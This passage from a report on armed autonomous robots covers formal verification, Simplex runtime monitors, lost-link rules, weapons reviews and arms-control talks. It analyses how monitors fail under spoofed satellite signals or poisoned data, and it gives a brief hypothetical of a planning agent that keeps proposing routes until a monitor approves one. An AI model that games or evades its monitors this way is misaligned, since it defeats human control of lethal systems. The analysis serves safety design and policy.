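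The attackers found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. After the programme ended, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try to take over the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Most of these accounts come from people who ran or worked on the programme. The result is still impressive, because the attackers had six weeks with the source code, which is more than most of the weapon testers in GAO's 2018 review had.

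### What the HACMS proofs left out

The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and the attackers had no physical access, a condition that is less likely to hold for a ground robot that an enemy could capture. The proofs also don't cover jamming, flooding the radio with messages, or timing channels, through which one program can extract another's secrets from how long operations take. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The engineers proved that the partitions held, but they argued only informally from there to the security of the whole aircraft.

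Gaps like these can leave bugs in software that has been proven correct. Fisher and colleagues describe a random testing tool that found 325 bugs in various compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a processor can run. Some were in a compiler with a proof of correctness, in a part the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware.

The proofs also did not cover harmful orders in the correct format. Cofer and colleagues deliberately assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because a military might need to do that. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this makes the design vulnerable if the protocol permits harmful messages in the correct format.

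An armed robot differs from the HACMS aircraft most clearly in how it uses its camera. The helicopter could lose its camera and still fly home safely. An intruder in the camera partition could still send false data to the rest of the mission computer, which checked the data but couldn't always detect false data that looked plausible. On robot 4, those data include the label "armed person". The HACMS design would probably keep the robot inside the fence and let a recall through, but it wouldn't stop an altered image model from selecting the wrong person as a target.

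Proofs also take a lot of work. Writing seL4 took about two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven. DARPA says that the programme's tools have reached parts of the US government and industry, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* notes that few have adopted the secure autopilot built for the quadcopter. The work that proofs require is another reason to reserve them for small parts like the fail-safe unit.

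### How a runtime monitor works

A robot's software sometimes produces a dangerous command even when it is exactly what the engineers installed. Isolation doesn't prevent this, but a runtime monitor can. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, called Simplex, which has three parts. A high-performance controller does the job but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller does something simple, such as stopping. The monitor switches control between the two.

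On robot 4, the high-performance controller would be the learned driving software. Several times a second, the monitor reads the robot's position and speed and calculates where the robot would stop if it braked now. If that point is too close to the fence, the monitor disconnects the learned software from the motors, and the safe controller applies the brakes. Engineers can test the safe controller thoroughly because it only has to stop the robot reliably, not patrol a depot.

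Engineers first proposed Simplex as a way to test new controllers and update them while a system was running, so it suits a weapon whose software keeps changing. But the monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. If the robot is moving at 8 metres a second and is 10 metres from a wall, it is too late to switch to the brakes.

A safety filter is a gentler alternative that changes the learned controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot within its limits. Near the fence, for example, it might slow the robot instead of stopping it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that filters can cause chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth.

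### Stopping before the fence

Suppose robot 4 drives towards the fence at 8 m/s. It takes 0.5 seconds to react to a stop signal and then brakes at 2 m/s². For speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*,

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* = 8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 2) = 4 + 16 = 20 m

With a safety margin of 5 metres, the monitor must act when the robot is 25 metres from the fence. If everything works, the robot stops 5 metres inside the fence.

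The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so a slower robot can go much closer to the fence. At 4 m/s the robot needs 6 metres to stop, and the monitor can wait to act until the robot is 11 metres from the fence. At 2 m/s the monitor can wait until 7 metres. A safety filter could use these figures to slow the robot gradually and let it patrol along the inside of the margin.

Now suppose that, because of false satellite signals, the robot is 40 metres further towards the fence than its receiver reports. When the monitor calculates that the fence is 25 metres away, the robot is already 15 metres past it. The robot needs another 20 metres to stop, so it ends up 35 metres outside the fence even though the monitor worked as designed.

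To allow for an error that large, the engineers could increase the margin from 5 metres to 40 and have the monitor act 60 metres before the fence. In a depot 200 metres wide, the robot could then drive at full speed only in a strip 80 metres wide. They could also bury a signal wire 25 metres inside the fence, like the wire that keeps a robotic lawnmower in a garden, and have the monitor act when the robot crosses it. An enemy's false satellite signals wouldn't affect the wire. The wire is a good solution for a depot, but it would work poorly for a robot that advances with its platoon.

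The monitor also depends on the brakes. On wet grass, the robot might slow at only 1 m/s² and need 36 metres to stop. If the monitor still starts braking 25 metres from the fence, the robot will stop 11 metres beyond it, even without enemy interference.

### Monitors around learned controllers

The best-known example on a full-sized aircraft is the US Air Force's X-62A, a test jet that flew dogfights under AI control. According to The Air Current, the jet's safety monitor dates from the late 1990s and tracks more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human pilot. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it installed learned software. The teams could therefore rewrite the learned software quickly, even for dogfights in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at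 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

In April 2026, an AI agent on the same jet used live infrared data to carry out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*). A parallel campaign tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users (Aerospace Testing International). These results are encouraging, but when the jet's safety system trips, the last step relies on a trained pilot in the cockpit, and the depot robots have no one on board.

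In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter behind a learned controller and flew a quadcopter through outdoor forest at up to 7.5 m/s, with no pilot to rescue it. The filter took about 91 microseconds on average to correct a command, so computing time was not an obstacle. It needed accurate distances from the drone's depth camera, and the team adjusted its settings by hand. If they made the filter too cautious, the drone had trouble reaching its goal.

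*FastBridge* (2026) reports four consecutive collision-free flights with a different filter. The filter missed its time limit in 7 of 4,092 cycles, or 0.17%. Its mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the drone and has not yet been extended to the physical drone. Four flights are also far too few to show a low failure rate.

The closest result to the depot robots comes from a mobile robot following a path. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports tests of a Simplex monitor in two kinds of simulation and then on a physical robot. The monitor kept the robot safe when researchers introduced faults and when the main controller was a model trained to imitate examples. It could choose among several safe controllers, which let the learned one keep control in more situations than a single cautious backup would. None of these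 experiments included a weapon or an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

### Keeping the guarantee after an update

Wan and colleagues worked out when the army could replace the learned software every week and still rely on the monitor's old test results. The monitor must calculate the complete set of permitted actions from its own information, using nothing supplied by the learned software, and no action may bypass the monitor. The bound on the risk of a violation then stays the same whatever software proposes the actions, even if an enemy wrote it.

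A monitor that judges each proposal separately can lose this protection. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of dangerous proposals, and the software proposes another action after every refusal. If every proposal is dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor approves at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% after ten tries, and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% after fifty

A planning agent at the depot that keeps suggesting patrol routes until one passes would have the same effect as malicious software. Retrying doesn't help with the fence rule, because a robot travelling at full speed 25 metres from the fence is only permitted to brake.

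### What a monitor can't check

A monitor can easily compare a robot's speed with a speed limit because both are numbers. Whether robot 4 may lawfully shoot a person depends on who the person is, what they are doing, whether they are trying to surrender and who is nearby. A monitor would need its own image model to assess any of this, and that model could make the same mistakes as the one it was checking.

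Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies here. Take a real attacker with a rifle and a farmer with a hoe. Let *f* be the chance that a monitor permits fire at the farmer, and *m* the chance that it blocks fire at the attacker. Let *d* measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

*f* + *m* + *d* ≥ 1

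If attackers and farmers produce identical readings and the army will accept blocking at most 10% of shots at attackers, the monitor will permit at least 90% of shots at farmers. With *d* at 0.5, it will permit at least 40%. No monitor using the same readings can do better. To improve on this, the robot needs a better sensor, a closer look or a person who has other information.

A monitor can still reduce the harm from a wrong choice. It could allow fire only within a marked sector and cut power to the gun after 30 rounds until an operator approves more. Thirty rounds is three seconds of fire at the rate assumed earlier for the depot guns. This limit might protect the people behind the first farmer, though not the farmer himself.

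Some situations also have no safe state for the backup to reach. If a robot carrying a wounded soldier stops under fire, the soldier may die, and if it keeps going, it may drive into a minefield. A robot that brakes on a railway crossing is in serious danger even though it is within its speed limit. Engineers can add a second backup, such as returning along the route the robot came by, but each addition complicates the part that was meant to be simple and gives them more to test. The lost-link problem also remains, because a monitor can't determine whether a commander who is out of contact wants the robot to stop.

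### Three designs for the depot

The builders could choose among a sealed fail-safe unit, a unit on the main network, and a unit with its own receiver that accepts only the three restricting messages. In the third design, the unit sends health reports through a one-way outbound link, and a mechanic updates its software by cable.

| | Isolated unit | Fully networked unit | Narrow separate channel |
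|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Someone has to reach the robot or wait for the timer | Works from anywhere on the network while the link is up | Works within range of a separate transmitter |
| Jamming | Has no effect on the timer | Blocks recalls along with all other traffic | Blocks recalls if it covers the second frequency, but not the timer |
| Breach | An intruder needs physical access or a compromised supplier | An intruder with the right keys can change the unit's limits or software | An intruder with the key can stop the robots but can't loosen their limits |
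| Stale data | Lists get older until the next visit | Lists can be current, but a false update also spreads quickly | New protected sites arrive by radio, but removing old ones requires a visit |

All three would have the same trouble with false satellite signals if they used a satellite receiver for the area limit.

The isolated unit is the hardest to attack but does badly when plans change. If a ceasefire begins at midnight and the timer runs until 06:00, the robots may keep shooting for six hours unless soldiers go out and stop them. A two-hour timer would reduce the wait, but six robots, each visited twelve times a day, would require 72 visits.

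The fully networked unit handles the ceasefire well as long as the link works. It is also the only one of the three that can both add and remove entries as the data change, for example by removing a clinic that has closed. That may be worth the risk for an unarmed supply robot, where a wrong setting usually means a late delivery, but on a machine gun it exposes the last safeguard to the same intruder or faulty update the safeguard is meant to stop.

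For the depot, the narrow channel looks like the best compromise. It allows a recall, and someone with a stolen key can't make the robots more dangerous than their crew intended. But restrictions can pile up. If the control room adds ten no-fire circles a week and nobody clears them, the robots may eventually be unable to fire in most of the depot. The control room could give temporary circles a signed end time, say ten minutes for a passing patrol. But the unit would then rely on its own clock to restore permission to fire, and a clock error could restore it while the patrol is still in front of the gun.

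## What laws and military policies require

No rule that applies to armed robots would require the depot's builders to choose the narrow channel over a sealed unit or a fully networked one. Most set a goal, such as a reliable way to stop the weapon, and leave the engineering to the builders. The rules also differ a lot in how binding they are. A treaty binds the states that join it, but a defence ministry can usually rewrite its own policy without asking parliament.

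### The US directive, its late update and a Senate bill

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the usual definitions of autonomy, has the most detailed rules. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones. Under the midnight order, the depot robots would shoot at people, so they would need approval. If the army had bought them as semi-autonomous weapons, the commander couldn't send that order until senior officials approved it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

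The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, autonomous cyber tools or systems that aren't weapons. A planning agent might therefore fall outside it, even if the agent could send six armed robots to the wrong gate. Tan finds it unclear where such agents belong in the Pentagon's categories, and expects that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon.

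The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) requires a yearly review of the directive, as well as an update that was due in early September. By early December no new version seemed to be public. Vincent's 2 December account of the plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command lists deadlines for robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but does not mention a new directive. The Pentagon may have finished the update without releasing it. Outsiders can't tell whether any new version covers weapons that learn, and the 2023 version has no rule written specifically for them.

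Tan wants the update to settle a problem with stale data. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a "specific target group", so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. But if the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The drones, rather than the commander, would then be deciding which tanks belonged to the original group.

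A bill in Congress would turn much of the directive into law and make parts of it stricter. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), also known as S.4697 or the HALO Act, on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Its prospects in this Congress are poor because time is short. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Unless the bill passes before then, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it. Schiff is a Democrat, so a new version might do better in committee, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

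### Stopping the weapon

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off. These rules don't require a permanent radio link or a remote recall. A depot robot with a sealed timer and an area limit could arguably comply, although it might keep firing for six hours after a ceasefire.

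The 2023 directive also has no specific rule for a lost communications link. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The HALO Act would restore this rule and extend it to autonomous weapons. When communications fail, a weapon on an uncrewed platform could engage only targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

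This would settle the lost-link dilemma in favour of stopping, at least for new targets. If the commander had marked two intruders before a jammer cut the link, the robots could still fire at them. The midnight order is harder to judge because the commander has selected a class, armed people inside the fence, but no individuals. The bill lists individuals, groups and "general classes" of targets together, so a lawyer could argue that selecting a class is enough for the robots to continue. Another lawyer could reply that each robot would still be selecting individuals whom nobody had chosen. The second reading seems closer to the bill's purpose, but it would also let an enemy disarm the depot with a jammer. The sponsors should clarify the wording because the rule matters most in this case.

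Other governments have mostly accepted the general idea of an off switch. More than 50 states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative that is not legally binding. Under it, states should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. The UK's 2024 policy on dependable military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, implements principles from 2022. These allow people to control a system by supervising it in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so a British robot would not necessarily need a live link either.

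In papers submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control during the whole task, it cannot be stopped, its effects are indiscriminate, and it undergoes "evolution", meaning that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. The papers appear to require all five together. If so, a weapon that learned on patrol and selected its own human targets would be acceptable under this test as long as it could be switched off. A ban this narrow would cover very few weapons that any army wants to build.

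Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires those responsible for an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This duty falls on people and doesn't require every weapon to be recallable, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a robot may patrol for hours, which gives its commander much more time to learn that something is wrong. If the robot has lost its communications link, the commander may know that the attack should stop but be unable to stop it.

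### Intruders and false data

The most widely accepted text on this point is a set of eleven guiding principles adopted in 2019 by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Under one principle, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing. The principle does not require states to adopt these safeguards, so a state could comply even if it considered them and rejected them as too expensive.

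Directive 3000.09 sets more substantial requirements. Designers must include protection against tampering and intrusion, and testers must repeat cyber tests during development. Weapons that use AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could make it fail.

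This monitoring rule comes closest to addressing the problem of outside data changing a robot's behaviour without a break-in. It would apply if the depot robots began to receive an allied drone's tracks, or if farm workers started walking through the depot at night. But it doesn't limit the age of a target list or specify who must check it. The entry for the school in Minab had been out of date for years, so a program that looked only for changes in incoming data might not have flagged it.

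The HALO Act would also require that operators get timely feedback on the "quality and sufficiency" of the data a weapon relies on. Such a warning could have helped the new watch on the USS Gettysburg, who did not know that the identification equipment was faulty, but only if the software could detect its own fault. The act would require records of target data and operators' actions too, which would help investigators find out whether a wrong shot came from a bad sensor, a bad list or a bad order.

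The bill also calls for cyber tests every quarter, which is frequent for a tank but not for software. An army that updates its robots every week installs 13 versions a quarter, so on average 12 of them would never get their own cyber test.

New Pentagon software rules deal with the update route more directly. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that chief information officer Kirsten Davies signed the rules on 31 August and that they took effect on 8 September. They apply to software across the department, including national security systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, military organisations must treat the automated systems that build and deliver software as critical infrastructure and protect them according to the importance of the mission. They must also list the components in each program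 and assess outside components for security weaknesses and foreign influence. At the depot, these measures would make it harder for an intruder to use the update server to reach all six robots at once.

The rules also cover code that AI systems write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat such code as unverified, and that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If one of those datasets turned out to be poisoned, engineers could use the record to find every program that relied on it.

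However, under the same policy, military organisations should reuse existing software by default. This saves money and lets engineers concentrate on fewer components, but it also means that a fault in a widely used component affects more weapons.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes a clause in NSPM-11 meant to prevent outsiders, including suppliers, from being able to disable, degrade or "materially modify" a government AI system. Read strictly, the clause rules out a robot that installs whatever its supplier sends. An army could still use a supplier's updates if its own staff tested each one before installation, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

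### Tests and approvals after a change

The directive requires further testing when a weapon changes after its first operational tests, to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Each new operating state, which is a mode such as "watch", "hold" or "fire", needs its own tests. A change to the table that shows how the weapon can move between states may mean testing the whole weapon again.

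This can miss changes like the depot's lower firing threshold. That change gave the robots no new mode and left the table, the fence limit and the recall unchanged, yet it would make the robots fire at some unarmed people they used to ignore. A careful test director would want to test it, and the directive gives the director of the Pentagon's test office the authority to require a test. But whether that happens depends on a much smaller office learning of the update and judging it important.

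The bar for requiring new approval from senior officials is higher. They must review a modified weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before and take it outside the earlier approval. The HALO Act would lower the bar to changes that "materially differ" and drop the condition about the earlier approval's scope. Neither text specifies numerically how large a difference must be. If changing one threshold in an algorithm led a robot to shoot at farmers, one official could reasonably decide that the change was too small to be a substantial difference, while another could decide that its effect made it substantial.

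The directive also treats the ability to change a weapon quickly as a safety feature. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This makes sense for a robot that mistakes hoes for rifles, but only if testing can keep up with the reprogramming.

Outside the United States, the rules on learning are general. The Political Declaration is unusual in mentioning "self-learning or continuously updating" systems. Under it, states should use processes such as monitoring to make sure that these systems' critical safety features have not got worse. The British principles call for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, especially as it learns or moves to a new setting. Neither document sets a maximum interval between checks, but checks under either would probably reveal that a depot robot's alert threshold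 had fallen from 0.80 to 0.65, if somebody made them in time.

### When learning makes a weapon new

A weapons review is a state's examination of whether it can lawfully use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires one whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. Its directive still requires legal reviews, explicitly including reviews of the "modification" of a weapon as well as its purchase.

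Reviewers normally look at a weapon's design, test results and intended use. This works well for a rifle, because it stays the same from month to month. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long held that a state should repeat the review when it modifies an approved weapon. That leaves open how large a modification must be to require a new review.

Treating any change to a model's parameters as creating a new weapon would be a clear rule, but an unworkable one for a robot that learns on patrol. The self-adjusting depot robot moved its threshold 60 times in 60 alerts, so lawyers would have had to review it as a new weapon 60 times. The rule would also cover changes that have no effect, such as two identical units swapping places in a model.

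It makes more sense to ask whether an update has changed the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects its legality. Legality depends on whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether its effects can be limited. Changing the colour of the operator's map affects neither, but if an update makes the robots worse at recognising people who are trying to surrender, the old review no longer supports their use. Someone has to test the update to find out whether it affects legality, so the legal question depends on the same test evidence that keeps going out of date.

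States could also review the permitted range of changes in advance. Lawyers might approve any threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, and engineers could build a simple monitor that keeps learning from moving it outside this range. The robots could then adapt a little without a new review, and the one that drifted to 0.65 would have stopped at 0.80. Limiting the threshold alone would not be enough, because a retrained image model can raise everyone's scores while the threshold stays within its range. The approved limits would also have to cover results on a fixed set of test scenes, including farmers with tools and people with their hands up.

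This seems the most workable approach to onboard learning, provided the limits are narrow. If designers can't say in advance how much a weapon's behaviour might change, reviewers have little basis for approving it.

Weapons reviews also do not cover a connected robot's target list, because the list is not part of the weapon. A wrong entry on the list can make a lawful robot attack a school without anyone modifying the robot. The relevant duty is again in Article 57, which requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A review could still examine whether the robot depends on data that nobody will have time to verify.

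### The cost and speed of repeated review

The main objection to repeated review is that soldiers may die while they wait for a better weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed this concern in a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should finish within ten days after reviewers receive the necessary information.

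The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that the ban on repeat reviews applies only to the same configuration and the ten-day limit is a general target. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the guidance by 10 November, so some details may have changed.

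The memo applies only to counter-drone weapons, and much of it is reasonable. A service gains little by repeating a test that another service has already done on the same system. But the incentives favour approval. An official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to a joint task force, while the published summaries mention no such duty for an official who approves one. A reviewer who is unsure whether an update counts as a "material change" therefore has a good reason to say that it doesn't.

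The cost of waiting depends heavily on how long a review takes. If the depot robots' model loses two percentage points of accuracy a week, as assumed earlier, and every update waits ten days for a legal review, the robots' accuracy is lower by

2 × 10/7 ≈ 3 percentage points

That loss matters, but it is probably tolerable for a machine that can kill the wrong person. If the review takes six months, the same calculation gives about 52 points and the robots become nearly useless. The speed objection is therefore strong against slow reviews but fairly weak against quick ones.

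Staffing is a separate problem. A team that takes ten days over each review can finish about 36 a year, but weekly updates would require 52, so the army would need two teams for this one type of robot. It could avoid most of that work by using overnight regression tests to find the updates that change the robots' behaviour enough to matter. If only one update in ten did, the lawyers would have about five full reviews a year.

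Because small changes add up, the army would still need a full review at fixed intervals, say every six months. None of these measures gives reviewers more evidence. If an update needs 208 days of range trials, a ten-day legal review would lack most of the evidence it needs.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 parties can block a decision because the treaty works by consensus. The 2023 report of its preparatory expert group, which all the parties accepted, concluded that states must, where necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits resemble the timer and the fence rule in the depot's fail-safe unit.

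The group met again in the first week of September 2026 to finish its recommendations. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the two countries had raised doubts about any agreement. The group still adopted a report, but nothing in it is legally binding, and Løvold (2026) calls it "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

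The parties then met for a five-day review conference in November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes an opening dispute over the rights of observers. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year.

Løvold describes how the proposal's wording weakened. By Thursday evening, its key parts were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations still dispute. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 both were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

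Without the words "prohibitions and restrictions", the instrument doesn't have to forbid anything. It could be a treaty that bans weapons nobody can stop, or a list of good practices that repeats the 2019 principles. The expert group has two years, until late 2028, to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding.

Opinions of the result vary. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The UN Secretary-General had wanted the treaty finished by the end of 2026, so even by Nakamitsu's account the process is behind schedule.

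The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Under these bans, the midnight order at the depot would be illegal however good the robots' sensors were, because its targets are people. A robot that kept learning on patrol might also be illegal, since its makers would struggle to show that its behaviour was predictable. The robots could still guard the gate and report what they saw, or fire when a person had selected the target. The ICRC noted that in October 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto.

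Some governments argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, while more than 100 wanted new law, arguing that these weapons raise new problems. Russia led the opposition to new law, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report that relays The Guardian. Existing law already covers a lot, including the duties to verify a target and to suspend a mistaken attack. But it has no explicit rule on lost links, software updates or onboard learning, so each army decides how to apply the general duties to them.

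The American position is less clear. The US government said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week, but it hesitated to accept a binding treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith. Løvold, whose newsletter openly favours a treaty, instead describes the two countries as gradually weakening the text together. Both accounts may be fair, since a delegation can work hard for a consensus and still want a weak one.

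Antena 3 lists European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting or being open to a new protocol. It also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that opposed new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. The lists overlap, perhaps because some of these governments would accept a binding protocol without wanting one.

Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did so, and agreed their own treaty in 2008. Without a veto, they could write much stricter rules. But neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons would probably not bind them either.
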